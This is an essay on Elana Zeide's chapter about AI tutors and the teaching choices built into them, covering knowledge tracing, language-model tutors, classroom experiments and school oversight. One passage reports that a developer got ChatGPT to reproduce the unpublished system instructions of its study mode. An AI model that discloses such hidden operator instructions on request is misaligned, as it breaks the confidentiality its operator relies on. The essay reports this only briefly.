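# Elana Zeide's "Robot Teaching, Pedagogy, and Policy": AI tutors, the teaching choices built into them, and who answers for those choices

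## The chapter and how an automated tutor works

"Robot Teaching, Pedagogy, and Policy" is a book chapter by Elana Zeide, an American law professor, about software that teaches. An AI tutor presents material to a student, assesses the responses and selects what comes next. Zeide argues that in doing so it also settles questions of teaching and education policy that, in a public school, belong to teachers and communities. She posted the chapter as a preprint in August 2019. It appeared in July 2020 as chapter 42 of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (Dubber, Pasquale and Das, 2020), on pages 789 to 803.

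Zeide works mainly on privacy and on how automated systems affect people's access to education and jobs. According to her faculty page, University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Elana Zeide*, she joined the university in 2020 after fellowships at UCLA, Princeton, Yale and New York University. She was previously a litigator at Cravath, Swaine & Moore and, before becoming a lawyer, a journalist and pop culture columnist in London and New York. She has also advised two education companies, Macmillan Learning and Blackboard. A more recent biography, Silicon Flatirons' *Elana Zeide*, also lists a 2023 work on AI in hiring, *The Silicon Ceiling*, and a forthcoming article on the failures of federal student privacy law.

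Zeide largely leaves aside whether AI works in classrooms, the question that dominates most debate about it. Kronk (2019), in *Personalized Learning and AI in Education*, a press report that quotes the chapter at length, describes her main concern as the conflict between teaching software and the way existing schools operate. Her reason for this focus is clearest in an earlier article. Zeide (2017), in *The Structural Consequences of Big Data-Driven Education*, imagined an "impossibly perfect world" in which the tools perform as intended, companies use student data only for school purposes and the analysis hides no bias. Even then, decisions about teaching would have moved from the school to the company. Unlike an objection based on poor performance, hers still applies when the software improves, and AI tutors have improved a great deal since 2019. But Zeide cannot use this approach to tell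 a principal whether the pupils will learn more.

The "robot" in the chapter's title is software. In EDUCAUSE Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, an article from the same month as the preprint, Zeide wrote that AI in education was "not embodied", though it might draw on cameras or microphones. Humanoid teaching machines have since appeared in school districts' plans, and Vasquez Heilig (2026), in *Should This Even Have to Be Said?*, reports that a district in New York paused its plans after a public outcry. Dubber and colleagues' index lists "personalized learning systems" under "robots" and gives the pages of the whole chapter. It also has an entry for "codified pedagogy", meaning teaching and policy choices fixed in software.

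"Personalized learning system" is Zeide's usual term for a platform that automatically adjusts content, pace or feedback to each student. The phrase was already overused by 2019. The research institute Data & Society (2016) had complained in a primer that it was unclear what such systems offered, and Zeide put the words in quotation marks in her EDUCAUSE article because of the "hype machine" around them. The term covered several kinds of product. Some gave students different material depending on their answers, such as a review of a concept instead of more practice problems. Others let the pace vary. Zeide reported in 2017 that students at Summit schools stayed with a concept until they mastered it, whatever their classmates were doing. The most elaborate products, known as intelligent tutoring systems, did more than lead students along a preset path.

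Sources differ on how common these last were. Zeide thought in 2017 that they had yet to reach the mainstream, while Baker (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in education*, a survey for the OECD, wrote that they had millions of users in mathematics classes. Four years of growth may explain some of the difference, but definitions may explain more, since Baker's category includes systems that keep students on a topic until they understand it and offer hints on demand. He describes such a tutor as combining models of the student, the subject and how to teach, and observes that products tended to be sophisticated in only one of these and very simple in the others. Zeide's account, in which every part works well, is therefore closer to a design plan than to most of the products schools could buy.

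### Three steps, performed by software

Differentiated instruction is teachers' term for adapting lessons to each student. In a passage that Kronk quotes, the chapter breaks this into three steps: the teacher observes how the student performs, assesses their progress, and chooses the response most likely to help. By 2019, software had performed each of these steps, with varying efficiency.

An automated tutor observes students by logging data about them. The platforms in Zeide's 2017 article recorded when students logged in, which parts of a video they watched and how they paused before answering a question, along with device identifiers and sometimes location. No teacher with thirty pupils could collect as much. But a program can log only what passes through the screen or a sensor. In EDUCAUSE Review, Zeide gives the example of a student with a bad cold who answers a question wrong. An instructor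 who notices the cold may discount the error, while the program just records a wrong answer.

To give the program something to measure answers against, developers divide a subject into a knowledge map of concepts and skills. The program keeps a profile of where each student stands on the map. With a good map, it can find the cause of a student's difficulty. In Zeide's example, a poor chemistry grade might come from an algebraic concept the student failed to grasp the year before rather than from the chemistry.

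One long-established method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, shows how an answer becomes an entry in the profile. For each skill the program stores a probability *p* that the student has mastered it. It also stores the chance *s* that a student who knows the skill slips and answers wrongly, the chance *g* that a student who does not know it guesses right, and the chance *t* of picking the skill up while working on one problem. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate:

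*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

The program then adds *t* times the remaining doubt. Suppose *p* starts at 0.5, with *s* = 0.1, *g* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.1. One correct answer raises the estimate to about 0.84, and a second raises it to about 0.96. A wrong first answer would have lowered it to 0.2. Developers often set the threshold for mastery at 0.95, which this student would pass after two problems. The formula does little to help the student with the cold, because it allows for slips at the same rate for everyone, sick or well.

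The program chooses a response using what Zeide calls a tutoring model, which contains the available ways of teaching, combined with records of how earlier students fared under each. Her 2017 article gives an example, which she describes as greatly simplified. A student needs three tries to get a practice problem right, and the system adds this to the student's profile, producing a pattern that Zeide labels ABCD. The system can show a new video or send the student back to the relevant part of earlier lectures. It plays the video because, among past students with pattern ABCD, 70% of those who watched a new video answered the next set of questions correctly, compared with 55% of those who reviewed old material.

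The rule is to pick whichever option has the highest success rate among students with the same profile. This is sensible, but the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Three in ten of the earlier students still failed after the video, and the data don't show whether the present student resembles them or would have done better with the lectures. The 15-point gap also doesn't prove that the video made the difference. If keener students tended to end up with the video, they might have scored higher either way. Zeide notes in her EDUCAUSE article that such models rest on correlation and do not establish causes. A company could find out whether the video helps by assigning the two options at random for a while, but it would then be running an experiment on pupils.

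### Advising the teacher or replacing the decision

Products differ in how they use the 70% figure. Zeide distinguishes data-informed decisions, which a teacher makes with advice from software, from data-driven systems, in which the software selects the next step itself.

The usual data-informed tool is a dashboard, a screen that summarizes students' progress for the teacher. Some dashboards of the period graphed each student's mastery concept by concept. Others were cruder. One early-warning tool gave each student a red, yellow or green light for the likelihood of passing. A teacher who sees 70 against 55 on such a screen can also consider the student's cold, or that the student has already watched four videos this morning and is sick of them. An automatic tutor plays a fifth video without taking these things into account.

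By Zeide's account, most school technology in 2017 advised teachers rather than making choices for them, but the two kinds overlapped. Baker reports that personalized learning systems often came with dashboards, so one product could choose a student's next exercise and also inform the teacher about it. He also describes a middle position, in which the software makes moment-to-moment choices within goals and guidelines the teacher has set. Zeide recognizes that the effect of these systems depends on how far educators defer to them. If a teacher with 150 students has no time to check the reason for a dashboard warning, the software is in effect making the decision.

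### Tutors built on language models

Zeide wrote before chatbots could tutor. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) described ChatGPT as "becoming one of the most widely used learning tools in the world". Such chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that produce text a small piece at a time. Each piece depends on the whole conversation so far and on the model's many numerical settings, which are set during training.

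Without further work, such a model makes a poor tutor because it gives students the answer. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), where educators compared tutors from several companies, a mathematics specialist praised Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for getting some work out of a very unwilling student. OpenAI's GPT-4o "simply gave the student the answers to the questions". Google chose which comments to print, and they favor its own model. Still, the complaint is about a teaching choice, and a teacher looking for where that choice was made would not find a tutoring model with a video and a lecture in it.

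Training determines part of how an automated tutor teaches. *LearnLM* (2024) describes the method Google's team used. They gathered example conversations, each opening with an instruction that described the teaching behaviour in the rest of the conversation, and trained the model to reproduce that behaviour. Human raters then labelled replies by how closely each followed its instruction, and the team used the labels to build a second model that scores replies. Finally, they tuned the tutor towards high scores, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The example conversations helped somewhat, but the reinforcement learning helped much more, because the raters' judgements captured fine distinctions in how a tutor should follow an instruction over a long exchange.

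The team based their approach on instructions because they had given up on defining good teaching. The schools, companies and agencies they consulted dealt with so many ages, subjects, cultures and philosophies that the right behaviour for one could contradict the right behaviour for another. The team concluded that the developer or teacher should specify the tutor's behaviour in system instructions. These reach the model before the student's first message and take precedence over anything the student types. They can run from one sentence to many paragraphs. In one example from *LearnLM*, the tutor is told to move to the next topic once the student has answered three questions correctly. This is a mastery threshold like the older program's 0.95, but written in plain English.

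Experts who compared transcripts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by an average of 31% on the team's measure of preference strength, and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11%. Experienced tutors played the students in those transcripts, so the figures reflect experts' views of good tutoring and don't measure how much a real pupil would have learned.

OpenAI took a quicker route with its study mode, which guides a student through a problem step by step. It first built the mode by adding system instructions to its existing models, and staff wrote these with teachers, scientists and specialists in pedagogy. This let the company revise the instructions quickly in response to students, though it accepted that the tutor would sometimes make mistakes or behave inconsistently. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. The announcement describes the instructions but does not print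 them. The software developer Willison (2025), in *OpenAI*, got ChatGPT to reproduce them, and judged the text genuine because several different attempts produced the same result. Under these instructions, the tutor should ask about the student's goals and grade level, and if the student doesn't answer, it should pitch its explanations at a 10th-grader, who is about 15. It should teach through questions, hints and small steps, and a line in capitals forbids it to do the student's work.

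If Zeide's student who needed three tries brought the same problem to study mode, the tutor would have the student's messages and, according to CSUN's notice to its students, *ChatGPT Edu study mode now available*, any images or PDFs the student uploaded. It would have no record of which parts of a video the student skipped, and it would draw on earlier chats only if the student had left the memory setting on. Nothing in the published design corresponds to *p*. The failed attempts stay in the conversation as text, along with anything the student has said about grade level, and the next reply depends on all of it. That reply might be a hint, a question, a short quiz or a request to explain the last step. It can also depend on the student's mention of a cold, which a log of right and wrong answers would not record.

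Several parties therefore shape the tutor's reply. The company shapes it in training, and whoever writes the system instructions (who may be the company, an outside developer or a teacher) shapes it before the lesson begins. The student shapes it by typing, and in study mode can also switch the tutor off mid-conversation and return to ordinary ChatGPT. Teachers and developers, by contrast, told Google's team they wanted a tutor that would follow its instructions even when a student tried to get round them.

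Zeide's three steps still apply to tutors built on language models, and so does the term data-driven, since no teacher stands between the student's message and the reply. Her tutoring model no longer fits, because a language model has no closed list of options and doesn't look up a success rate for students with pattern ABCD. The raters in the LearnLM project scored how faithfully replies followed an instruction, but a reply can follow its instruction exactly and teach the student nothing. Predictability is also lost. Zeide's system would play the video for every student with that profile until the figures changed, while study mode may treat the same mistake differently on two different days.

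It is too early to dismiss the profile and the knowledge map. OpenAI listed progress tracking across conversations among the features it was exploring for study mode. In 2026 Shin and Yoo, of Seoul National University, gave a language model 1,406 records of how 29 students had worked through mathematics problems and had it infer which pieces of knowledge the problems required. This was a step towards designing new tasks for those students. The trial was preliminary and involved very few students, but a language model has now produced the kind of skills inventory that Zeide described in 2017.

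## The teaching and policy choices built into the software

Zeide argues that no list of skills like the one Shin and Yoo's language model produced is neutral, even if it looks like a neutral description of mathematics. Someone decides which skills to include and how finely to divide them, and a school that buys the software accepts those decisions. In a passage of the chapter that Kronk quotes, she writes that automated tools let educators delegate "the pedagogical and policy decisions that shape school curricula, metrics, and standards". The index in Dubber and colleagues lists this as "codified pedagogy".

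A 2012 essay for the Connected Learning Alliance had already used a similar idea, "programmable pedagogy", to describe the conduct, knowledge and practice that developers code into educational devices. It drew on the sociologists' "hidden curriculum", meaning the obedience and rule-following that children pick up at school without formal lessons. Zeide's phrase, "invisible infrastructure", is more about the buyer. In EDUCAUSE Review she argued that choosing a system's variables creates rules about what matters in education, and that the people who install the system don't explicitly consider those rules. Her best example is software that specifies learning outcomes. A college that adopts it has in some ways replaced its standards with a different rubric, and she thinks educators often overlook this, though she gives no figures.

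### What counts as knowing something

Zeide wrote in 2017 that a map of competencies does not simply mirror reality. A problem from a Turkish high school shows how such a map can go wrong. Students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reproduces one AI tutor's instructions, which set out four steps: find the slope of the first line, recall that parallel lines have equal slopes, write the new line in point-slope form, and simplify.

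A student can solve the problem without finding the slope. The new line can keep the same *x* and *y* terms, so its equation is 2*x* − 3*y* + *c* = 0, and substituting the point gives *c* = 13. The teachers who prepared the material anticipated this method and instructed the tutor to accept it. Without that one-line instruction, the tutor might have steered a student with a valid method back to slopes.

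The threshold for mastery is easier to see because it is a number. The student in the earlier calculation, with the same knowledge each time, would move on after one correct answer with a threshold of 0.8, after two with 0.95, and after three with 0.99. A higher threshold takes more time but sends fewer students on without the skill. A developer who sets 0.95 for everything makes this decision for the school, which might reasonably want three problems on adding fractions, because later work depends on it, and only one on a topic that never comes up again.

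### What the tutor tries to maximize

In Zeide's example, the new video beat the old lectures by 70% to 55% on the next set of questions. Suppose that on another test a month later, 40% of the video group passed, compared with 50% of the group that reviewed the old lectures (these two figures are invented). The video would then be better if the goal is to do well on the next set of questions, and the old lectures would be better if the goal is to remember the material a month later, but the software would be working correctly with either goal.

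A designer who compromises between the immediate and later results still has to decide how much each counts. If the immediate result has a weight of *w* and the later one a weight of 1 − *w*, the video scores 40 + 30*w* and the review scores 50 + 5*w*, so the video scores higher whenever *w* is above 0.4. The designer can't determine from any amount of student data whether *w* should be 0.3 or 0.5, since that depends on what the lesson is for. Designers also have a practical reason to favour the short-term target, because its results arrive within minutes and the others require another test.

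Both of those targets can at least be measured. Zeide's wider concern in EDUCAUSE Review is that such systems have to codify the results they treat as best, so better grades, more skills or higher retention may crowd out aims such as creativity or raising citizens capable of self-government. Developers could try to represent these aims in data, but she expects the proxies to be crude. She argued in 2017 that the design of a shopping site may affect which widget a customer buys but doesn't change the widget, whereas software used in a lesson changes the product itself.

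This concern grows with the share of the school day the software takes up. A tutor that drills algebra for half an hour leaves plenty of time for class debate, and schools were judging themselves by test scores long before they used such software. The concern is much stronger where one platform delivers most of the instruction and also decides who has passed.

### What the tutor records and reports

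A tutor can respond only to what its developers chose to record. The student with a bad cold is affected by one such omission. Zeide pointed to a broader omission in 2017, when platforms could not capture teamwork and similar skills, although research increasingly tied these to success. The records may also come from students unlike those using the tutor. A system trained at one kind of college in California may be less accurate in another part of the country.

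Collecting more data can help, but it has drawbacks. Some colleges' early-warning systems register when a student stops going to the cafeteria for lunch, according to EDUCAUSE Review. That could reveal a student in trouble, but it also means the college monitors where students eat. Zeide warns that constant monitoring makes students less willing to take risks or say what they think.

Dashboards also sort students into categories. If a dashboard uses red, yellow and green lights, someone has to decide how likely failure must be before green turns to yellow, and a teacher who sees only the color can't tell a student just over the line from one far past it. Some warnings are accurate but don't help. Zeide mentions a tool that predicted that 80% of an organic chemistry class would not complete the semester, but the professors already knew this and had no idea what to do about it.

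A helpful warning doesn't settle which student the teacher should help first. In the University of Gothenburg's *The rise of automated teaching technologies*, Neil Selwyn, an education researcher at Monash University, asks whether the system should send the teacher to a struggling girl who rarely attends and will probably fail, or to a boy at the top of the class. He reports that teachers who consider such dilemmas get annoyed because they would want to know about the students' home lives, the task and the sort of day everyone has had.

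People still choose how to use the categories. Zeide recounts how the president of Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland sought predictions of which students were likely to fail. He wanted to encourage them to leave before the university reported its enrollment, which would have improved its retention figures. Another university could have used the same predictions to offer those students tutoring. The president made the bad decision, so the case is a poor example of software determining policy by itself.

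Another choice is which attempts should count. In an ordinary classroom, most wrong answers are forgotten by the end of the lesson. Zeide argued in 2017 that learning platforms merge practice, assessment and credentials, so early mistakes could end up in the digital equivalent of a transcript. She compared this with the expunging of juvenile criminal records, which is meant to let people leave parts of their past behind. A company could delete practice data every term, or keep it and report only the final result. At the Turkish school, marks for both the practice problems and the exam that followed counted towards students' final grades, because the researchers wanted students to try hard at both. This also gave students a reason to get the practice answers by any available means, including asking a chatbot.

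### Experiments on the design of tutors

Many students did ask. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the fall of 2023. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

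The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same window and the same model but had instructions to offer hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also contained the correct answer to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Adding each tutor's estimated effect to the control group's average gives these scores out of 100:

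| Practice with | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its exam scores did not differ significantly from the control group's. The GPT Base results show the same reversal as the invented video figures, but in less than 90 minutes. A company that judged its product by practice scores would conclude that GPT Base worked better than the textbook.

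GPT Base's prompt included instructions to help the student through the process of solving the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully. It did not include an instruction to give answers away, but the most common message from students was "What is the answer?" The ordinary-looking instruction to do as the student said had left the main teaching decision to a teenager with a grade at stake.

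The two tutors differed in their willingness to give answers, but also in that only GPT Tutor had the correct solutions. When the researchers asked GPT Base the question students asked most often, it was right just 51% of the time. If its errors had misled students, they should have done worse on exam problems that matched the ones where GPT Base tended to reason badly. Bastani and colleagues found no evidence of this and concluded that students were mostly copying. Their conclusion is persuasive, although testing a third tutor with the solutions and no rule about hints would have settled the question.

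The experiment supports Zeide on two points. Instructions that students never saw changed how much they learned, and the students often didn't notice the effect. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. A school relying on practice scores and student surveys would have missed the harm.

The study gives less support to Zeide's claim that authority passes to companies. A mathematics teacher at the school led the work on the materials, teachers supplied the solutions and common mistakes, and the researchers wrote the template around them. OpenAI provided the model. The exam came straight after practice, so nobody knows which group would have remembered more a month later.

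A trial at Harvard had a better result but provides less evidence about design. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with an active-learning physics class, in which students work on problems instead of mainly listening. This was a far tougher comparison than a textbook and notes. Students learned more from the tutor in less time and reported more engagement and motivation, according to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. Miller told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the result was "shocking", given how well the course was already taught.

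The trial shows that a tutor fitted to a particular course can do very well. It compared the tutor with a class, not with a differently designed tutor, so it can't show which of the tutor's built-in choices helped. The part most relevant to Zeide may be the researchers' advice to use AI to introduce students to difficult material and to keep class time for advanced problems, projects and group work. This advice leaves teamwork to people, and it is a curriculum decision that the researchers made openly.

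Later work fits the view that design matters more than the brand of AI. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between platforms or between versions of a model. That comparison would have grouped GPT Base and GPT Tutor together, because both ran on GPT-4. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes mentoring for disadvantaged students with an AI that could not give answers and focused on strategy and reflection. It suggests that the value of AI in education may depend less on the model than on the teaching design and rules around it. This cautious conclusion comes from a single program, but it agrees with the Turkish results.

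### Textbooks and teachers have values too

One objection is that none of this is unique to software. Textbooks also divide up a subject and leave things out, standardized tests have pass marks, and teachers have favorites. Zeide accepts much of this. She wrote in 2017 that ordinary grading is interpretive too, and that marks may depend on whether the teacher reads the essays before or after lunch.

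She replies that software can be consistent without being objective. Her example in EDUCAUSE Review is Amazon's hiring algorithm, which looked for the characteristics of the company's successful employees. Many of these were men, so the system favored men, with no sign that Amazon intended it. Such an algorithm can apply the same rule to every applicant and still be unfair to women. Selwyn goes further, arguing that even a simple "if X then Y" rule isn't neutral, because somebody had to decide what X and Y are.

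This argument counters the claim that software has no values, but it doesn't explain why software should worry us more if everything has values. A consistent bias may even be easier to correct than a teacher's moods, since a company can fix it once for every school. But Zeide thought in 2017 that the size and complexity of these systems would make errors hard to find.

Her better reply is that the public has less chance to argue about the values in teaching software than about those in textbooks. Textbook choices in America provoke public and often heated debate, while schools often adopt teaching software ad hoc. Schools have long bought services from companies, but in the chapter, as Kronk quotes it, she says that until recently most outside software handled organizational rather than academic tasks. She would let communities hand over teaching, but she wants them to consider it as carefully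 as they would a textbook or a standardized test.

That comparison works well for policy choices, such as what students must learn and what standard counts as success, but less well for pedagogical ones. School boards don't vote on when a teacher should give a hint, and parents rarely know how their child's teacher decides. When software takes over these decisions, it mainly displaces the teacher's judgment. Scale also matters here, because a teacher who gives hints too early affects one class, while a default setting can affect every school that uses the product. Zeide observes that personalized systems are still standardized in this sense, because the same rules determine what each student sees, even when the material differs.

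### Changing the instructions

Language-model tutors weaken one part of Zeide's argument. In EdSurge's *Should Robots Replace Teachers?* (2021), Selwyn described how Summit Learning and a European system, Century AI, recommended what students should do next, a decision teachers would normally make. A teacher who disliked the recommendations could do little about the rules behind them. GPT Tutor's rules were about a page of ordinary English, so a teacher could read them, object to the ban on full solutions and write a different rule the same day.

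This helps only if the teacher can see the instructions and has some reason to suspect them. The example that Bastani and colleagues print contains a mistake. It describes the student as learning about conditional propositions, a topic in logic, but the problem it sets is about parallel lines. A mathematics teacher would spot this at once, but the students couldn't because neither tutor showed them its prompt.

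Plain-language instructions also leave a lot undecided. GPT Tutor's instructions are to begin with as little information as possible and give more if the student still struggles, but they don't define struggling. For an older tutor, someone had to choose a threshold, such as two wrong answers or ninety seconds of silence. With a language model, what counts as struggling depends on the model's training, and it's possible that nobody at the company ever thought about it. "Codified" is therefore not quite the right word, since part of the pedagogy isn't written down anywhere.

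A teacher cannot change every teaching choice by editing a prompt. The Hechinger Report covers a March 2026 paper by Chung and colleagues on tutors that use reinforcement learning to tailor both the explanations and a student's path through the material. A developer who trains a tutor this way has to decide what earns a high score, which could be the student's next answer or a test a month later, and makes that decision before a teacher types any instructions.

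## What a school should do before and after adopting an AI tutor

Zeide wants schools to treat buying an AI tutor as a policy decision, because the tutor lets them outsource the lesson itself. In a passage of the chapter that Kronk quotes, she describes a "displacement of authority and accountability" away from institutions that usually make such decisions in public.

Suppose an AI tutor keeps a girl on fractions for three weeks. If her teacher had made that decision, her parents could ask him why, then go to the principal and the school board. When the software makes it, the teacher may not know the reason, and the people who do know work for a company in another state. Zeide wrote in 2017 that families would have to deal with "remote corporate communication structures" and might not understand any explanation they got. The school still has to answer the parents' complaint, but the company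 controls the decision. The company answers mainly to the school, through a contract the parents have probably never seen.

### The comparison with textbooks

Zeide's benchmark is the scrutiny that communities give to textbooks and standardized tests. In some U.S. states, including Texas and California, a state board reviews textbooks and lists the ones it approves, while in others the districts choose for themselves. Either way, reviewers can read the whole book before anyone buys it, and a parent who objects to a passage can point to the exact page.

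Textbook reviewing can be poor. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped California choose mathematics textbooks in the 1960s, recalled in his memoirs that several fellow reviewers had rated a book whose pages were blank because the publisher hadn't finished it in time. Public debate also tends to focus on evolution and American history, so a badly ordered algebra book may be approved with little discussion. A district that gave an AI tutor only this much attention would learn very little about how the tutor teaches.

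Software is harder to review, even for people who do it well, because the company can change it after the purchase. MagicSchool, an education software company, supplied schools in Bend, Oregon, with a chatbot called Raina. On January 28, 2026, it withdrew Raina from students over concerns that children would form unhealthy relationships with the character. Almost two weeks later, parents protested against Raina at a school board meeting, and the district's IT director defended it in interviews. Neither side knew that the company had already withdrawn it. Baires (2026), in *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot. A tech company shelved it*, reports that the company had announced the change in a newsletter. The case complicates Zeide's point about accountability, since the company acted on the parents' worry before the district did.

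A second difficulty is that a tutor built on a language model has no complete text to read, so reviewers have to try it out. Standardized tests are therefore the more useful half of Zeide's comparison, because test publishers try questions on students before the answers count. A district could write thirty typical student messages, including a wrong answer, a correct answer by an unusual method and a plain request for the solution. Because the tutor's replies vary, the district could send each message several times before buying, then repeat the exercise after every major update. This would take a few teachers perhaps a day and give the board specific replies to debate.

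### Six steps for a school

Zeide's most practical advice is in an EDUCAUSE Review article for colleges. It covers procurement, training, oversight, policies and participation, and ends with six questions for anyone considering an AI system. Most of it also applies to schools, although a small district has far fewer people to do the work. She says little about how a school would notice that a step had failed, but later cases suggest some signs.

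The school should start by listing the decisions it is about to hand over. Zeide's questions "What decisions don't we see?" and "Who controls the content?" can help with this. For each decision, such as the mastery threshold or whether practice errors go in the gradebook, the school can set the rule itself, leave it to teachers or accept the company's default, which is often reasonable. The list should be complete enough that the principal can tell a parent who decided that a child must repeat a unit.

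The next step is the contract. Zeide tells colleges to look closely at a company's obligation to provide data about their students and to choose a company that will respond when problems arise. After what happened in Bend, a district should also require the company to notify a named person before changes take effect, so that officials don't first learn of a major change from a reporter. The district will have to decide which changes matter enough to report, because people will soon stop reading the notices if they cover every bug fix.

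Zeide would then train staff in the tool's shortcomings as well as its benefits. Training time is scarce, and a school has to divide it between how to use the tutor and what mistakes the tutor makes. Training on the mistakes is more valuable, and the vendor has less reason to offer it. Zeide expects people who don't know enough to question a system to reject it outright, especially if they fear it will replace them. It is just as likely that busy teachers will accept whatever appears on the screen.

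Even well-trained teachers need to know when they may overrule the software. Zeide asks for clear criteria, using the example of child welfare, where predictions help caseworkers decide which complaints to investigate. A caseworker may understand the family better than the program does, but may also override it out of bias. A teacher could show similar bias by waiving extra fractions practice only for children whose parents complain. A school might let teachers overrule the tutor freely on anything that lasts one lesson, such as a hint, but require a one-line reason when the decision affects a grade or placement. Those reasons are worth reading every term. If there are none, probably nobody is checking the tutor. If the same reason keeps appearing, the school should change the setting that teachers are overruling.

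Zeide also wants continuous checks on whether the tool works better for some groups of students, and whether it is producing "better numbers but not better outcomes". The Turkish experiment shows why the school needs a measure from outside the product, such as a test that students take without the tutor. The school also needs enough students to compare groups reliably. If 12 of the 20 students in a group pass, the rate is 60%, but the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points. With 500 students, the margin would be about 4 points. A small school could easily mistake chance for unfairness, or miss real unfairness, so it should combine its results with those of other schools using the same product. It is a bad sign if scores rise inside the product but stay flat outside it, or if the average improves while one group declines.

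Zeide puts participation last and admits that schools often skip it because it is messy. It belongs much earlier, since students and teachers can change little once the district has signed a contract. The district must also decide whether students and teachers can stop a purchase or only comment on it. Bend had a technology group that included parents, but one member, a lawyer for a children's online safety organization, told Baires that every attempt to reduce technology hit "a brick wall". Even if such a group meets regularly, parents may have no option but to protest.

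### What a supervising teacher adds

The override step is based on the assumption that a professional who checks an AI tutor's work will improve it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), provides the best evidence on this. It reports a seven-week trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools, run on Eedi's mathematics platform, which many British schools use in class. After getting the first question in a unit wrong, 91 students received a pre-written hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat either to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM, and a human tutor read every LearnLM message before it was sent.

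The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, had to revise each draft until they were happy to send it as their own. They approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. About 2% more needed a change of only one or two characters, almost always to an emoji. The most common reason for editing or rewriting a draft, given for 44.3% of the 926 they changed, was pace. LearnLM kept asking students to explain themselves after the students had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone or added a personal touch.

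The paper reports five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts, and no harmful content. But the check for errors covered only the drafts that tutors had changed. It would have missed mistakes in drafts they approved unchanged, so 0.1% is a minimum. A high approval rate is also hard to interpret, because tutors can approve more drafts when the drafts are good or when they are too tired to check carefully. A school could tell the difference by occasionally planting a wrong draft and checking whether tutors catch it.

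The students' results, adjusted for how well they had done before, were as follows:

| Support after a wrong answer | Correct on second try | Correct on any later question in the unit | Correct on first question of next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human supervision | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column matters most because it comes closest to measuring lasting learning. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. Both organizations have an interest in the product, but they published the interval and described the trial as exploratory.

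The main gap for Zeide's argument is that no students used LearnLM without supervision, so we can't tell from the trial how much the tutors' edits contributed to learning. The edits may have kept frustrated students working, but they may also have cut short some of the questioning that helped students with the next topic.

The trial also did not establish how much work supervision takes. Tutors switched between supervising and teaching during the same class, so the researchers could not measure how many students each could handle. 82.4% of tutors chose help with several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature, and an informal test afterwards also suggested that it helped with this. Supervision still takes considerable work. If reading a draft takes ten seconds (an assumed figure), reading 3,617 drafts takes about ten hours, not counting edits, and a teacher with thirty students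 in the room doesn't have that time. However, three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned new ways of teaching from the drafts.

By the time the paper appeared, Google had built LearnLM's abilities into its main Gemini models, and the paper recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone repeating the work. A district that bought an AI tutor because of this trial would get a different model from the one the human tutors had checked.

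### Poorer schools and the cost of judgment

Some schools have the staff time to read drafts and others don't. Zeide warned in 2017 of a "two-tier system" in which underserved schools rely almost entirely on the software's decisions, while better-funded schools let teachers depart from those decisions or add their own assessment. A teacher at a better-funded school would make some allowance for the student with a bad cold, who would just get another set of problems at an underserved one.

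Supporters of AI tutors point out that poor students often have no tutor at all. An AI tutor could help those students and still widen the gap between them and students who have human tutors. If an unsupervised AI tutor produced 60% in the last column of the trial's results (an invented figure), a school that replaced hints with it would go from 56.2% to 60%. A school that already had human tutors and had them supervise LearnLM would go from 60.7% to 66.2%. Both sets of students would gain, but the gap between them would grow from 4.5 points to 6.2.

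A poor school should not turn down the tutor for that reason. It could use its limited staff time where mistakes do lasting damage, leaving hints to the software and having a teacher review any decision to hold a student back. Developers could address pace, the most common reason for edits in the trial, by letting students move on once they show they understand. States and charities that pay for tutoring software in poor districts should also pay for some of the teachers' time.

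### The robot in Salamanca

In June 2026, the school board in Salamanca, a small city on Seneca Nation land in western New York, approved buying a humanoid robot called Sally. The price was nearly $60,000, according to ABC News' *New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike AI robot teacher after backlash* (2026), an Associated Press report. The robot could move its arms and hands but not walk, and came with a virtual assistant for tutoring at home. The district paused the pilot on July 24, after parents and teachers raised concerns about student data and the teachers' union attacked the manufacturer, Realbotix, over a sister company's ties to sex dolls.

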